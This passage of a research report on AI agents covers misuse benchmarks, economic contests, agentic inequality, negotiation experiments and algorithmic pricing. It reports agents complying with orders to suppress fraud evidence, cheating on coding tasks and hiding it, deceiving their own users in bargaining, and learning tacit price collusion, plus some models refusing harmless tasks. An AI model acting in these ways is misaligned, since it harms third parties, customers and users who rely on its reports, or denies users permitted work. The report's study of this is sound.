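The AgentHarm scores are approximate because the sample was small and GPT-5.4 judged the answers, including its own. Still, the drop from about half to 4% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is too large for those problems to explain. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found a similar difference between OpenAI models when it tested agents with instructions to suppress evidence of fraud and violence for a company's benefit. GPT-4.1 always complied, while o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused. Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro complied in eight and nine runs out of ten, and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied every time.

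Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks, Opus 5 refused more often than Mythos 5.1 (93.75% versus 85.7%). Both models would have had further safeguards in normal use. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

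Refusal also depends on the software around the model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks in a setup without a safety check or an explicit option to refuse. With both added, the models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks, and GPT-5 still completed 99% of benign ones.

A model that looks safe in a simulated test may be unsafe on a real device. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out misuse on physical phones with commercial apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 6% on the simulated AgentHarm test, completed 43 of 50 tasks on the phones. The open-weight models in the study, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, almost never refused. One of them recognised about 69% of the requests as harmful when asked to judge them, but carried out nearly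 all of the same requests when given them as tasks. The study's definition of misuse comes from Chinese regulations, which cover fraud and harassment but also posts that discourage marriage or flaunt wealth, so some of the missing refusals reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. Others are plainly failures, such as when agents ordered materials for explosives.

Misuse is also harder to prevent in longer tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares six models on harmful agent tasks. The models complied in 0–7.3% of cases when tested on a single unsafe decision, and in 14.5–47% over a whole interactive task. GPT-OSS-120B went from 0.9% to 47%, although it refused 95.5% of AgentHarm requests in *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026).

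### Goals that leave the harm unstated

The request in most of these tests is openly harmful. But half the runs in ODCV-Bench only pressured the agent to hit a target, and some models broke more rules under that pressure than when explicitly told to achieve the outcome. The agent came up with the dishonest method itself, as the program behind the dial did.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how stating the harm affects whether agents carry out a task. They built 600 office tasks in which the request and every screen looked harmless individually but together revealed a danger. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a 40°C hot tub, and another that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Agents built on Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, excluding specialised computer-use models, went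 ahead in 17.5–91.6% of such runs. When the user's request included a sentence describing the danger, the range fell to 1.1–22%.

Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 did much better, causing harm in at most 3.6% of runs even when nobody mentioned the danger. This was partly because they did less. For example, Claude Opus 5 also stopped on 24–33% of the harmless versions, which would annoy an honest user.

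The users in *SEAM* mean no harm, so it does not directly measure misuse. It does suggest that many agents will resist less when a person describes only the desired result than when the person also describes the damage. Participants in the study by Köbis and colleagues also cheated most when they gave this kind of instruction. A vague goal can therefore weaken both the person's reluctance to cheat and the agent's resistance to helping.

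Users who would rather not know how an agent met its target can also often avoid finding out afterwards, because the agent may not tell them that it cheated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Three models cheated in 264 runs and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of them.

*CheatBench* (2026) reports that adding the general instruction "Don't cheat!" to a task can substantially reduce cheating but doesn't eliminate it. The guardrails in the die-roll experiments had a similar effect. The wording of the goal also matters. Agents cheated at chess far less when the prompt asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players instead of telling them to beat the best chess programs.

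Models still differ widely in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams on a task where they could cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. People who delegate can exploit such differences by choosing the agent that suits them. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past die-roll reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

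Someone determined to commit fraud can try one model after another until one complies, so the most obedient capable model matters more in their case than the average model. A taxpayer tempted to leave out some income is more likely to use whichever assistant is already on their phone. A refusal, or a question about whether the figure is complete, may be enough to stop them.

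## How rivalry and unequal access decide who gains

When a planning agent saves its principal $300, other people may gain, lose or be unaffected. The effect on society has four parts, any of which can accompany a private gain: new value, transfers between parties, resources people spend to outdo their rivals, and externalities.

### Four ways to gain $300

A fruit grower's agent reads a frost forecast and works out which trees the grower can cover before dark. The plan saves $300 worth of fruit. The grower gains and nobody loses, so the $300 is new value.

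Other gains are transfers from one party to another. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company's personal agents, called Dots, can detect that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request. If the shop agrees, $300 moves from the shop to the buyer.

Dots can also watch for apartments that suit the user. Suppose two people want the same apartment, and each values it at $300 a month more than their next best option. The person with the faster agent gets it, and the other misses out on an equal benefit. The city has no more apartments than before, and the two people have lost whatever they spent competing for this one.

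The delivery vans on the residential street create an externality. If the detour saves the company $300 but the noise and fumes do more than $300 of harm to the residents, society is worse off overall, although the company's accounts show only a saving.

The total effect on society is the new value, minus what people spent on rivalry, plus or minus the externalities. Transfers cancel out in the total, but they determine who gains. The money a swindler takes also counts as a transfer, but fraud is still harmful because victims suffer more than the loss of the money, everyone else spends time and money on precautions, and few people would count the swindler's gain as equal to the victim's loss.

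Many tasks mix the four. OpenAI's examples include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. The lower bill is mainly a transfer from the provider. If enough customers have agents that do this, the provider might stop imposing unexpected price rises on anyone, or it might recover the money from customers who have no agent. The user saves the same amount in both cases, so the total that users save is a poor measure of the benefit to society.

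### A contest for a prize of 100

In a contest, parties spend resources to win a prize whose size does not depend on their spending. Suppose two caterers, A and B, compete for a contract worth 100 to the winner. Each puts effort into its bid, such as research on the client and extra drafts, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock made this model well known in 1980. The numbers are illustrative.

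A makes x units of effort at a cost of a per unit, and B makes y units at a cost of b. On average, A nets

100x/(x + y) − ax.

A keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to A's expected winnings, and B does the same. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

100y/(x + y)² = a  and  100x/(x + y)² = b.

Dividing one equation by the other gives y/x = a/b, so a caterer whose effort costs half as much as its rival's makes twice as much effort. Adding the equations gives x + y = 100/(a + b). A wins with probability b/(a + b), each side spends 100ab/(a + b)², and A nets 100b²/(a + b)² on average.

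| Unit costs (A, B) | Effort (A, B) | A's chance of winning | Each side spends | A nets | B nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 25, 25 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5, 1 | 44.4, 22.2 | 2/3 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50, 50 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At first, caterers A and B each spend 25 on an even chance of winning 100, so each nets 25 on average. If A gets an agent that halves its costs, A wins two times in three and nets 44.4 on average, while B nets 11.1. Most of A's gain comes at B's expense. The rest comes from lower total spending, because B competes less hard.

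If B then gets the same agent, both caterers net 25, as they did at the start, but they now make twice as much effort and the client has twice as much to read.

Lowering the cost of effort has a different effect in a productive task. Suppose two gardeners grow vegetables to eat themselves, and x units of effort produce a crop worth 10√x. If each unit costs 1, the best choice is 25 units, which cost 25 and produce a crop worth 50, so each gardener nets 25, just like the caterers. If an agent halves the unit cost, the best choice becomes 100 units, which cost 50 and produce a crop worth 100, so each gardener nets 50. If only one of them has the agent, the other still nets 25.

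Unequal access therefore matters more in a contest. Without an agent, a caterer competing with others loses more than half of what they had, while a gardener who isn't competing loses nothing.

This also affects what people will pay. The agent is worth 19.4 to a caterer whose rival has none, and 13.9 to a caterer whose rival has one. At a price of 10, each caterer does better by buying it, whatever the other does. Each then ends up with 15 instead of 25, and the seller collects 20. At a price of 16, one caterer would buy and the other would do better without, so the contest would stay unequal. Strong demand for an agent can therefore mean that it creates value, or only that buyers would be worse off if their rivals alone had it.

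More rivals increase the waste. With ten equal caterers instead of two, each spends 9 and nets 1 on average, so together they spend 90 competing for a prize of 100. Agents that make it easy to send a bid, a job application or an offer on a flat could add rivals to contests in this way. Waste also rises when a small lead in spending does more to improve the chance of winning. If each caterer's chance depended on the square of its spending, two equal caterers would each spend 50 and net nothing on average. The race between trading firms to react first is closer to that case.

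The model overstates the waste in ordinary competition because it assumes that effort is useless to everyone else. A better bid may help a client choose the better caterer. Bakers compete partly by baking better bread, and a race between two drug companies can get a drug to patients sooner. The fixed prize is a good approximation for a single vacancy or a lawsuit over a sum of money, but not for most of what shops and factories do.

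### Agentic inequality

In the example, A had an agent and B did not. In practice, both may have agents that differ in quality or number. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that could result from differences in the availability, quality or quantity of agents.

*Availability* is whether someone can use even one agent. A company has to offer one where they live, the law has to permit it, and the necessary infrastructure has to exist. The person must also be able to afford it, understand it and use it in a language they know. Residents of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland could not get Dots at any price until December 2026. Someone in Ohio who cannot afford the subscription also has to go without. Sharp and colleagues also point out that some people choose not to use agents, so not every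 gap in use is a problem of access.

*Quality* covers reasoning and knowledge, speed, reliability, the ability to use outside tools and data, and disposition. An aggressive disposition may help an agent negotiate but make it bad at customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality, because reasoning determines which tasks an agent can do and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. In the caterers' contest, a better agent has the same effect as a lower unit cost.

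*Quantity* is how many agents someone can run at once. Several limited agents can outperform a single better one, particularly if they use different models, prompts or tools. Similar agents tend to duplicate each other's work, so running a thousand copies of an agent gives far less than a thousand times the benefit.

Even so, the side that can afford more has an advantage when quality is equal. Suppose both caterers pay 1 per unit of effort, but B can spend only 5. A's best reply is to spend about 17, which wins the contract 78% of the time. If the price of effort halves for both, each can buy twice as much with the same money, so A still wins 78% of the time. A general price cut therefore doesn't help B, although it does help poor users of a gardening agent.

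Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology because they are delegates. Someone with a better spreadsheet still has to operate it, so their time limits how much they gain from it. Someone with a hundred agents is more like the manager of a workforce. A better word processor might help a landlord write a firmer letter, but the tenant would still be dealing with the landlord. Agents can compete with each other directly by bidding, negotiating and planning for their principals, at speeds that leave people little chance to step in.

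The difference is partly one of degree, since employers have always delegated work and trading programs have competed with each other for decades. It seems new for a single product to act for its user in so many kinds of dispute and to cost so much less than an employee. The discussion of business management covers the experiments researchers have run on how much a better agent wins in a negotiation.

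Agents could strengthen dominant firms or help smaller ones compete. A dominant company can use its own data to build a better agent, attract more customers with it and so collect more data, which smaller rivals may be unable to match. But if good agents become cheap, a start-up could do work that used to need a large staff. Sharp and colleagues note that several studies of earlier AI tools found the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers. They doubt that agents would narrow the gap between workers in the same way, because the workers in those studies used AI to help with a job, and an agent may do the whole job.

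### How agents could narrow gaps

Paperwork offers the strongest case that agents could reduce inequality. Applying for public benefits can take hours of finding documents and filling in forms, and Sharp and colleagues observe that such burdens fall disproportionately on people with lower incomes. An agent could fill in the forms and look for entitlements the person didn't know about. Suppose a family is owed $400 but doesn't claim it, because claiming would take two days of unpaid leave that cost them $500. If an agent does most of the work and the cost falls to $100, they can claim the money and gain $300. A richer family whose accountant already handles the paperwork gains much less.

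This works because everyone who qualifies gets the money. The $400 is a transfer from taxpayers that the law already intended, and the saved time is new value. If a city instead gives fifty subsidised flats to the applicants with the most persuasive files, the same agent can help its user get one only at another applicant's expense. If every applicant had an agent, the files would get longer, but there would still be only fifty flats. A government that had been relying on people not to apply could also respond to a surge of valid claims by tightening the rules.

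Agents might also narrow gaps between customers and companies. Firms already use confusing page designs, false scarcity and hidden information to steer buyers, and Sharp and colleagues expect company agents to do this faster and on a larger scale. A consumer's agent could compare prices, flag a deceptive offer and negotiate. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help, such as challenging an unfair charge, that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Agents acting for many users could also identify a shared grievance and coordinate complaints.

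However, a customer's agent is of little use if the company's website blocks it. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that an executive at X threatened to ban users who tried it. Website owners install software to detect agents, developers find ways round it, and the owners install something else. This is a contest too, and Pattison and colleagues note that it wastes a non-trivial amount of value. A preliminary injunction in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the website as well as from the user.

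Website owners have reasons to object to agents. Heavy automated traffic is costly, and many earlier bots copied content or sent spam. But a company that profits when customers do not compare prices also has a motive to block agents that compare prices for them.

### What agents cost and who uses them

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it lowered the minimum plan required from $100 to $20 a month, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Computing costs were one reason for the original restriction, and OpenAI has since begun to route tasks to cheaper models. It says its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks. The entry price fell by four fifths in about nine weeks, so a gap in availability can close quickly. The gap may reopen, though, because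 OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year (Forlini, 2026).

Paying more still buys greater speed and quantity, two of the differences that Sharp and colleagues describe. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new $500 plan that has the highest usage allowance and runs OpenAI's coding tool eight times faster. At the same time, OpenAI reduced the allowance on its $200 plan. At launch, a subscription included one Dot, and the company planned to sell extra ones later and let users assign work to teams of them.

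Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Making the agent free removes the price barrier, but taking a cut gives Meta a reason to prefer that users buy things. A paid agent and a free one might therefore give different advice to someone who would be better off keeping their old television, though whether they do is unknown.

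Few Americans pay for AI. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites PNC Bank card data showing that about 2% of American households had a subscription, up roughly 155% from the year before. Most paid $20 a month. Among Bank of America's customers, the figure was about 3%. Agents are also less common than chatbots. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of American adults used agentic AI and only 18% called agents a good idea. For now, indifference or distrust may keep more people away than price does.

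AI use rises with income. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) presents Census Bureau data from mid-2025 showing that someone had used AI in the previous two months in 40.2% of households earning under $25,000 and 76.7% of those earning $150,000 or more. Only 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI instead of hiring a person.

Those answers date from June 2025 and cover all AI tools, most of which are not agents. The gap between rich and poor could have narrowed or widened since then, because habits have changed a lot. In polling described in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. One reason to expect the gap to last is that higher-income parents use AI more themselves and do more to encourage their children to use it, according to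 *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti 2026), a survey of American parents and teenagers.

The differences between countries are larger. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in early 2026, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. In many lower-income economies the share is under 10%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the following quarter, Microsoft's figures averaged 28.8% for the global North and 16.2% for the global South, and the gap was widening, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

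There is less evidence on agents, but it shows a similar pattern. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's AI browser and its built-in agent. People in richer, more educated countries were more likely to adopt the agent or use it actively, as were people in technology, finance, marketing and academia. Personal tasks made up 55% of the requests. The data come from one company's early users, who were probably not typical even of their own countries.

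Part of the gap between countries reflects the work people do. For *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each of 18,796 job tasks an agent could take over, then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. Tasks that people could at least partly delegate made up 48.7% of employment in high-income countries, 31.0% in middle-income countries and 22.5% in low-income countries, where more people work in farming and crafts and do physical tasks, such as picking coffee, that an agent cannot do.

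Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also expected middle-income countries to use AI less than their mix of jobs would predict, but found no evidence of this. Across 101 countries, the share of delegable work correlated with the use of Anthropic's Claude at 0.86. Income could drive both, so the correlation does not prove that a country's mix of jobs explains its AI use. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) nonetheless provides similar evidence for occupations. Whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks accounted for more of the variation in agent adoption than wages and education combined.

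If so, free subscriptions alone would not raise a poor country's use to a rich country's level. But these comparisons concern paid work. A farmer with little field work to delegate may still need to negotiate a loan, register a land title and claim a benefit, and would find an agent as useful for those tasks as anyone else would.

### Is this worse than unequal access to lawyers?

Rich people already hire better lawyers, tax advisers and tutors, and most societies tolerate it. Sharp and colleagues ask whether inequality in agents deserves a stricter standard, and leave the question open. One argument against a stricter standard is that an hour with a lawyer can cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent costs $20 a month or nothing. Even if agents don't bring perfect equality, they might well improve on what exists now.

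The contest model shows when this would be true. What each side nets depends only on the ratio of their costs. Suppose a landlord and a tenant dispute a sum of 100, and the landlord has a lawyer, so the tenant must spend four times as much for the same effect. The landlord wins 80% of the time and nets 64, while the tenant nets 4. If agents replace the lawyer and make the two equally capable, each nets 25. If agents halve both sides' costs, the landlord still nets 64 and the tenant 4. If the landlord's advantage instead grows from fourfold to tenfold, the landlord nets 83 and the tenant less than 1. The objection therefore succeeds if agents shrink the advantage that money already buys, and fails if they multiply it.

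Nobody has measured that ratio well. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks, setting stronger and weaker agents against each other, and recording how use varies by income. Until researchers do this, the answer has to rest on how agents differ from human experts.

A good lawyer has limited hours, so a client who wants twenty good lawyers has to outbid other clients for them. Agents can be copied, so a rich litigant can keep adding more, at least until the copies begin to duplicate each other's work. Agents are also cheap enough to use in small disputes. A company would not pay a lawyer to resist a $40 refund, but it could have an agent argue with every customer who asks for one. Unequal access to expertise could then spread to everyday matters where neither side used to have an expert.

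On the other hand, many everyday matters have a correct answer that a cheap agent can find. If the shop's policy promises a price match, a $500 agent cannot get a bigger refund than a free one. Sharp and colleagues likewise expect the benefits of better agents to taper off for some tasks, so that a basic tier is good enough. The comparison with lawyers is therefore reassuring for benefit claims, simple refunds and routine tax returns, where people mainly lack any help at all. It is much less reassuring for lawsuits, salary negotiations and competition for housing, where the result also depends on the other side's agents. A free public agent, one of the access measures considered later, would help the tenant in the example, but the landlord could still buy more.

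## Business management: bargaining, pricing and running a firm

### A market run by agents

In Anthropic's week-long experiment *Project Deal* (2026), stronger and weaker AI agents bargained with each other over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one deal, an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

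The company ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants did not know which until the end.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price, or an eighth of the $20 average. The gap was much wider for a broken folding bike, which a Haiku agent sold for $38 and an Opus agent sold to the same buyer for $65. In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

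The price differences are transfers between buyers and sellers. The additional deals may have created new value, since a trade usually leaves both sides better off, but some were probably deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made for the same items.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they bought and sold with Opus and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. It is hard to tell that you overpaid by two dollars for a used item with no going price. If customers can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have little reason to switch to a better one, so competition between AI companies may not close the gap.

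In this market, the quality of the agent mattered more than its instructions, and telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers whose agents were told to do so got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and no significant effect remained after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices.

This was a small pilot among volunteers who worked together and were spending their employer's money. Some asked their agents to be nice to colleagues. The price estimates come from completed deals, so they would be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades as well as at haggling. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder, which could widen the gap or lead people to watch for it.

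### Weak agents and costly mistakes

Simulations can test more models on more expensive goods. For *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected the retail prices of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had nine language models bargain over 50 of these items. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model.

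The researchers then compared deals between two strong agents with deals in which one side had a weaker one.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price, compared with two strong agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | GPT-3.5 (weak) | 14.1% lower |

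A weak agent cost sellers far more than buyers. The seller's profit would fall by an even larger percentage than the price, because the cost of the goods stays the same. These figures suggest that a small shop with a weak sales agent has more to lose than a shopper with a weak buying agent, although Zhu and colleagues worry mainly about shoppers whose phones run small models while merchants use large ones. For a shopper, a 2% overpayment on a $30,000 car is $600. The percentages are only a rough guide for everyday goods, because the most expensive properties dominate the averages.

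Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Several weaker models paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it. Typically, the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent revealed the budget despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller raised the price to match. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds.

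Even without such mistakes, a large budget made agents bargain less persistently. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, because agents tended to accept the first offer they could afford. A user who gives an agent access to a large bank balance might therefore pay more than one who sets a tight limit. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

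Structured feedback can also help a model get a better deal. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) scored buyers on the price they paid, how far they moved the seller and whether they got the product they wanted. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4o. Structured feedback on their bargaining raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.39 and GPT-4o's by 0.50. Both gains were larger than the 0.34 gap between the best and worst of the five models in the unaided comparison. Part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues comes from the scoring, since a buyer who pays a little more but gets the right camera does well on this measure. Still, the results suggest that someone who coaches a cheap model well could catch up with someone who uses a better model without coaching.

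An agent may also bargain differently when its user is involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. In one version, the agent worked alone from a description of what its user wanted. In another, it consulted the user (played by a second language model) during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user's preferences were the same in both versions, but agents with a user won 13.7% more on average. A conversation at the start produced about half the gain, and a user who only gave replies like "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

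Much of this gain probably came at the other side's expense, since having a user helped the agent claim a larger share but did little to help it find trades that suited everyone. The gain was 26% when the two sides split $100, and between 1% and 36% in three games about the price of a single good. In the two games where players valued several items differently and could both gain by trading them, having a user made no significant difference.

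Agents with a user were also less truthful. They told the other side that a flexible preference was a fixed condition in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents without a user. They misled or pressured their own user in 14% of negotiations, ranging from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, some misreported the other side's offer. One agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and then told the user that the system had finalised it. The deception did not bring better deals. Supervising an agent therefore helps less than it seems to if the user has only the agent's own reports to rely on.

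Platforms that block customers' agents often do so in secret, according to Pattison and colleagues. A shop could therefore use its own strong agent while blocking its customers' agents, and the customers might conclude that their agents were bad at shopping.

### Business advice in Kenya

Bargaining is only a small part of running a business. Owners also have to decide what to sell, whom to hire and what to spend money on, and good advice on these questions is expensive. One might expect a nearly free AI adviser to help most where advice is scarcest. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024).

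The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them three times before the experiment. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and computer shops. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen half got a WhatsApp assistant that used GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which few people in such studies read. The guide was a placebo, given so that both groups might feel equally obliged to report good results. Four more surveys over the next two months measured revenue and profit.

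On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median beforehand did about 15% better with it, and owners below the median did about 8% worse. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a loss that large in fewer than 1% of such experiments, but a gain that large in about 7%. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and reports only that the stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%".

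Otis and colleagues found that stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice, so the quality of their questions does not appear to explain the difference in results. A program trained to tell the two groups apart by their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. An early version of the paper, from February 2024, had attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks, but the later analysis found no such difference.

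Owners received nearly two dozen suggestions on average. Weaker owners were especially likely to act on generic ones, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their own business, such as a way to keep the power on during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

Generic advice, such as to cut prices, could hurt a business. Suppose a shop buys shirts for 80 shillings and sells 50 a week at 100, for a profit of 1,000. If it cuts the price to 90, it has to sell 100 a week to make the same profit. That could work on a busy street with a rival next door, but not in a village where everyone who wants a shirt already buys one there. The owner has to know which situation applies, and the assistant had only what the owner had typed to go on.

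This weakens the hope that cheap advice will narrow the gaps between entrepreneurs, although studies of employees have found the opposite pattern. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with most of the gain going to less experienced and less skilled staff. Otis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because entrepreneurs had to decide more for themselves. An entrepreneur has to choose the problem, the question and the answer, while a support worker is given a specific customer's problem and an assistant whose purpose the employer has already decided. Consistent with this, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that several uses of AI raised sales at an online retail platform whose managers had selected the uses in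 advance.

AI may widen the group of people who start businesses more than the group who succeed. The research review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites evidence that AI most strongly encouraged people without management experience or advanced business education to start businesses. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that most of the new entrants work alone, while the best results still come mainly from teams.

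The Kenyan assistant used a 2023 model and could only give advice. A current planning agent could ask about the village before recommending a price cut, or try the cut on one kind of shirt for a week and check the takings. It could also carry out a bad plan before the owner had time to reconsider. No one has repeated the experiment with such an agent. David Holtz, who co-wrote the study, told Columbia Business School that the assistant cost only a few dollars per person and that adding human coaches might help people choose between suggestions. A programme with coaches would cost more, but the coaches would provide the judgment that the weaker owners seem to have lacked.

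### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

In the caterers' contest, rivals competed harder when both had agents. Agents that set prices can instead make rivals compete less, at their customers' expense.

Suppose two kiosks sell ice cream on the same beach. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a high price, and 6 if both charge a low price. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the customers and earns 14, while the other earns 2. On any single day, a kiosk earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so competition should push both to the low price, where each earns 6.

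But the kiosks compete again tomorrow. Suppose each charges the high price until one cuts, after which both charge the low price for two days before going back up. Suppose also that each kiosk values tomorrow's money at 95% of today's. Over three days, a kiosk that keeps its price high earns 10 + 9.5 + 9.0 = 28.5, while one that cuts earns 14 + 5.7 + 5.4 = 25.1. Cutting no longer pays, so both can keep charging the high price without speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. It depends on each seller seeing the other's prices, caring about future profit and responding to a cut.

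People can work this out, but they often find it hard to coordinate without talking. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, were the first to show clearly that simple programs can learn the whole strategy by trial and error. They put two sellers in a simulated market and gave each a program that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and every price a. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best available prices afterwards. After each period the program updates one entry:

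new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the seller has just made, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state. The discount factor δ, which was 0.95, has the same role as γ in the Bellman equation. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Unlike the planner in the Bellman equation, the program has no model of how customers or rivals will react.

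The state was the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each seller had 15 possible prices, so there were 225 states and each table had 3,375 entries. At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time, they experimented less and chose the price with the highest entry more often.

The kiosk example shows how a table like this can come to favour high prices. Suppose both kiosks charged the high price yesterday, and one program's entry for cutting the price today is 180. It tries a cut and earns 14. The other program responds with low prices, and the best entry for the new state is 120. With α at 0.15, the entry for cutting falls to 0.85 × 180 + 0.15 × (14 + 0.95 × 120) = 172.2. If this keeps happening, the entry falls towards 128. Charging the high price for ever is worth 200, so the program stops cutting. The other program has learned in the same way that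 responding to a cut earns more than ignoring it.

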